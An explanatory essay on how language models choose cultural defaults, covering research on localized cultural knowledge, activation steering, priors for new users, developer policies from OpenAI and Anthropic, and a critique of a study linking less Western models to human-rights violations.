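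### Knowing a custom without using it

When people ask GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answers orange, although pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. It answers green if they ask about pumpkins in Japan. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to distinguish the knowledge stored in a model from the knowledge it uses by default.

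Researchers gave seven models questions with two possible answers, one American and one local, such as which of two names is more likely "here". They asked either in the local language without naming a country, or in English after a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". For most models and languages, asking in English and naming the country produced the local answer at least 10 percentage points more often than asking in the local language. The gap was 37 points for the smaller of two Llama models and 20 for the larger. For Aya, a small model built to be multilingual, the gap was 68 points in Bengali.

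Prompting isn't the only way to close the gap. Veselovsky and colleagues also changed the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, the numbers it calculates while processing a prompt. They averaged this activity over prompts that named a country and over otherwise identical prompts that didn't, and added the difference while the model was answering:

new activity = old activity + *α* × (average with country − average without country)

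Here *α* sets the strength of the change. The method, called steering, raised the share of local answers without naming the country in the prompt:

| Country | Language alone (%) | With steering (%) | Country named (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 56 | 70 | 91 |
| Russia | 55 | 74 | 86 |
| France | 60 | 67 | 90 |
| Bangladesh | 62 | 78 | 88 |

Guessing would score 50 percent, so the language alone barely helped. Steering recovered between a quarter and just under two thirds of the gain from naming the country. In English with no country named, Gemma chose the American answer 60 percent of the time, so its default on these questions was closer to chance than to a consistent American assumption.

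Naming the country made the models' stories slightly more alike, and a language model used as a judge rated them more stereotypical. Steered stories were nearly as varied as those written without a country, and the judge rated them less stereotypical than those written with one. But nobody from the countries concerned judged the stories. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, so a company that only rents a model usually can't use it.

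A single local word, such as the name of a dish, a city or a currency, also closed much of the gap. An assistant with memory could therefore infer the right society from an old conversation about dinner, if the software puts that conversation in the prompt. The word could also mislead the assistant, since many people in Ohio cook Japanese food.

These questions mostly tested simple facts, and a model that knows Turkish names may not know what Turkish hosts expect. But developers can use the same comparison to diagnose a wrong default. If the model gets a custom right once the prompt names the country, they can work on when it uses that knowledge. If it still gets the custom wrong, they need better information about the custom.

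### Choosing a starting guess for a new user

An assistant also needs a guess about each new user, and developers can change that guess without retraining the model. For example, they can use a wider prior, so that evidence about the user changes the guess faster. In the earlier calculation, the prior strength and the noise variance were both 4. Halving the prior strength lowers the average squared error after four observations from 1.25 to 0.89 for a user who starts 2 away from the centre, but raises it from 0.25 to 0.44 for one who starts at the centre. The assistant's first answer stays the same, so a wider prior doesn't help people who use it only once.

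A mixture prior represents several populations separately instead of averaging them. For example, an assistant might consider two societies equally likely. In one, 24 percent of hosts ask for shoes off and 10 percent put presents aside to open later. In the other, 90 percent ask for shoes off and 80 percent put presents aside. If a user asks for shoes off, the probability that they belong to the second society rises from 50 to 79 percent. If the two customs are unrelated within each society, the probability that this user puts presents aside rises from 45 to 65 percent, before the assistant has seen any evidence about presents. Many users then don't need to correct the assistant, but it gives the wrong advice to an American who asks for shoes off to keep the carpets clean and opens presents at once.

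If the developer knows the user's society, the assistant can start from that society's customs. CARESSES, a European and Japanese project that ran from 2017 to 2020, used this approach for robots that kept older people company. Experts in nursing across cultures helped supply assumptions about people from particular groups, and the robot's software stored how likely each assumption was to be true. The robot raised related topics in conversation and revised its assumptions based on what each person said. Only 33 residents of English and Japanese care homes completed the project's trial, too few to separate the benefit of the cultural knowledge from the benefit of having a robot at all.

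The CARESSES robot could correct its guesses because it asked about them. Asking is worthwhile if

cost of the question < chance of a wrong guess × cost of the mistake

For the shoe line, the chance of a wrong guess is 24 percent for an American host, 10 percent in the country where 90 percent of hosts want it, and 43 percent if the user is equally likely to come from either. An assistant should therefore be most willing to ask when it doesn't know the user's country. One short question about shoes is worth asking to get a suitable note, but a dozen about household customs would annoy almost anyone. A system such as CAPE can choose the most informative questions, but only on topics its designers thought of.

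A small local survey improves the guess without asking each user. If 90 percent of a society's hosts want the shoe line, more than 99 percent of random samples of ten will have a majority who want it. If only 60 percent want it, 37 percent of samples will have no such majority. Ten people are therefore enough to find a custom that nearly everyone follows, and mistakes about evenly divided customs matter less because any default would fail many users. This fits the finding that choices from fewer than ten car buyers could match a language model's prior. The sample does have to be random, because ten students from the capital may all be wrong about what their grandparents want.

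Data from another service can provide a much more personal starting point, but it also carries over that service's mistakes. If an old assistant wrongly concluded that someone likes blunt emails because they never edited its drafts, the new one will start with the same error and may treat it as more certain. Developers can limit the damage by importing what users said about themselves and treating the old assistant's conclusions as weak evidence.

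### What developers say their defaults are for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), a public description of how its models should behave, explains defaults mainly as a way to make behaviour predictable. Working out every answer from broad principles would be impractical, so it sets many defaults in advance. It also ranks instructions by authority. Users and developers can't override the highest rules, which forbid things such as helping with serious violence. A user's history or hints in the conversation can override the lowest-ranked instructions, called guidelines, even if the user never asks for a change.

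Most household customs would belong with the guidelines. But a model can weigh a guideline against a user's history only if someone has written it, and most cultural defaults are unwritten. OpenAI revises the document regularly. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should interact with teenagers and handle false premises, among other changes.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) also asked the public about the company's defaults, by having about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank possible answers to sensitive requests. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to read English. A model that ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec agreed with people about 80 percent of the time. That model had learned from human preferences, so some of the agreement may not come from the Model Spec. The average also can't show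 whether those who disagreed came from particular societies. OpenAI acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone where cultures disagree, and suggests that future work could define several.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies less on rules. It mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour it describes, but keeps some firm rules for high-stakes cases. It tells Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity and to help people on their own terms. This leaves more to the model's judgement, so users depend on what the model has learned about their society. If Claude has wrongly learned that a custom is universal in Japan, an instruction to respect diversity could make its advice to a Japanese user worse.

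OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) set limits on versions of ChatGPT for particular countries. A local version may change the language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts, and it must tell users when the law has required it to leave something out. The company was testing a version for students in Estonia that used the local curriculum. The limits are easier to apply to news than to etiquette, because local custom, such as whether to take one's shoes off, is the substance of an answer about etiquette.

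### Could less Western models be worse on human rights?

Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, warn that making models less Western may make them more likely to repeat discriminatory beliefs. They had five models answer the World Values Survey and measured how closely each model's answers matched those of people in WEIRD countries. Three models then checked each answer against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The researchers report that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4 percent more likely to give answers that violated it.

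The first column of figures below shows the average of the paper's five correlations between how similar a model is to a country and how WEIRD that country is. The other columns show the share of answers that violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or the human rights declaration of ASEAN, a group of Southeast Asian states.

| Model | WEIRD correlation | Universal Declaration (%) | ASEAN declaration (%) |
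|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 13.9 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3 | 0.24 | 14.7 | 15.8 |
| Qwen | 0.18 | 14.0 | 13.7 |
| BLOOM | 0.17 | 15.6 | 14.2 |

The gap of 2 to 4 percentage points is between GPT-4 and the two less WEIRD models. GPT-3.5, which was about as WEIRD as GPT-4, had almost the same rate as Qwen, and Llama-3 did worse than Qwen. Under the ASEAN declaration, the pattern reverses, with the three models that were more WEIRD averaging 15.3 percent and the other two 14.0 percent. GPT-4 may have done well because it was more capable or had better post-training, and five models are too few to separate these explanations from culture.

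The checking was also too unreliable to detect such small differences. On 150 answers that the researchers checked by hand, the three models' majority verdict was right 91 percent of the time. But if about 14 percent of answers violate a right, a checker that never flagged anything would be right 86 percent of the time. The checkers flagged some answers that only described what happens. For example, they counted it as a violation of political rights when GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections. And GPT-3.5, like BLOOM, agreed that a man should always know where his girlfriend or wife is.

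These results therefore give little support to the claim that less WEIRD models are worse on human rights. The worry behind the claim is still reasonable, because a default that copies majority opinion will copy harmful opinions too. In Tajikistan, only 23 percent of respondents said it is never justifiable for a man to beat his wife. A developer who used the survey to set a local default on that question would put women there at risk. A default about whether to take off shoes in a Tajik home carries no similar risk, so developers can adopt local customs without treating every local belief as a norm.

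### Local, universal or chosen by the user?

The case for local defaults is strongest when nearly everyone in a society does the same thing. In the earlier example of two countries, a local default for the shoe line was right for 83 percent of hosts, while a single default was right for 57 percent. People who rarely use an assistant or have turned off its memory benefit most from local defaults.

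But somebody has to decide what counts as local. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* quotes a person who worked on a planned version for the United Arab Emirates as saying the country hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI would still offer its global version there. A government's preferred answers can differ greatly from what people in the country think. Even if developers use an honest survey, the model can end up giving advice based on the majority's habits to minorities who live differently.

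A universal default is easier to test and explain, and harder for a government to influence. It also works well for much public behaviour, on which societies largely agree. But where customs differ, no default is neutral, and a developer who never chooses one will probably get whatever was most common in the training text. Switching to a model from another country may not help, since models from different countries often share the same skew.

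Letting users choose avoids having a company or government decide for them. It also suits people whose needs change with the task, such as the engineer in Pune with a client in Texas, who may want an Indian style when she writes to her uncle. But many people never change a setting. If a local default is wrong for 17 percent of hosts and a tenth of those hosts correct it, it is still wrong for about 15 percent. Users also can't correct an assumption they haven't noticed, or choose an option that isn't offered.

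Developers can combine these approaches by keeping facts and basic rights the same everywhere, starting from local customs where the evidence for them is good, and letting users override those customs. The difficult cases are customs that some people in a society regard as violations of their rights, such as expecting a woman to ask her husband before she takes a job. If she asks an assistant what to do, one that defaults to local custom might tell her to get his permission, while one that uses a universal default might tell her that she doesn't need it and leave out how her family could react. She may need to know both the custom and what the law allows before she decides.
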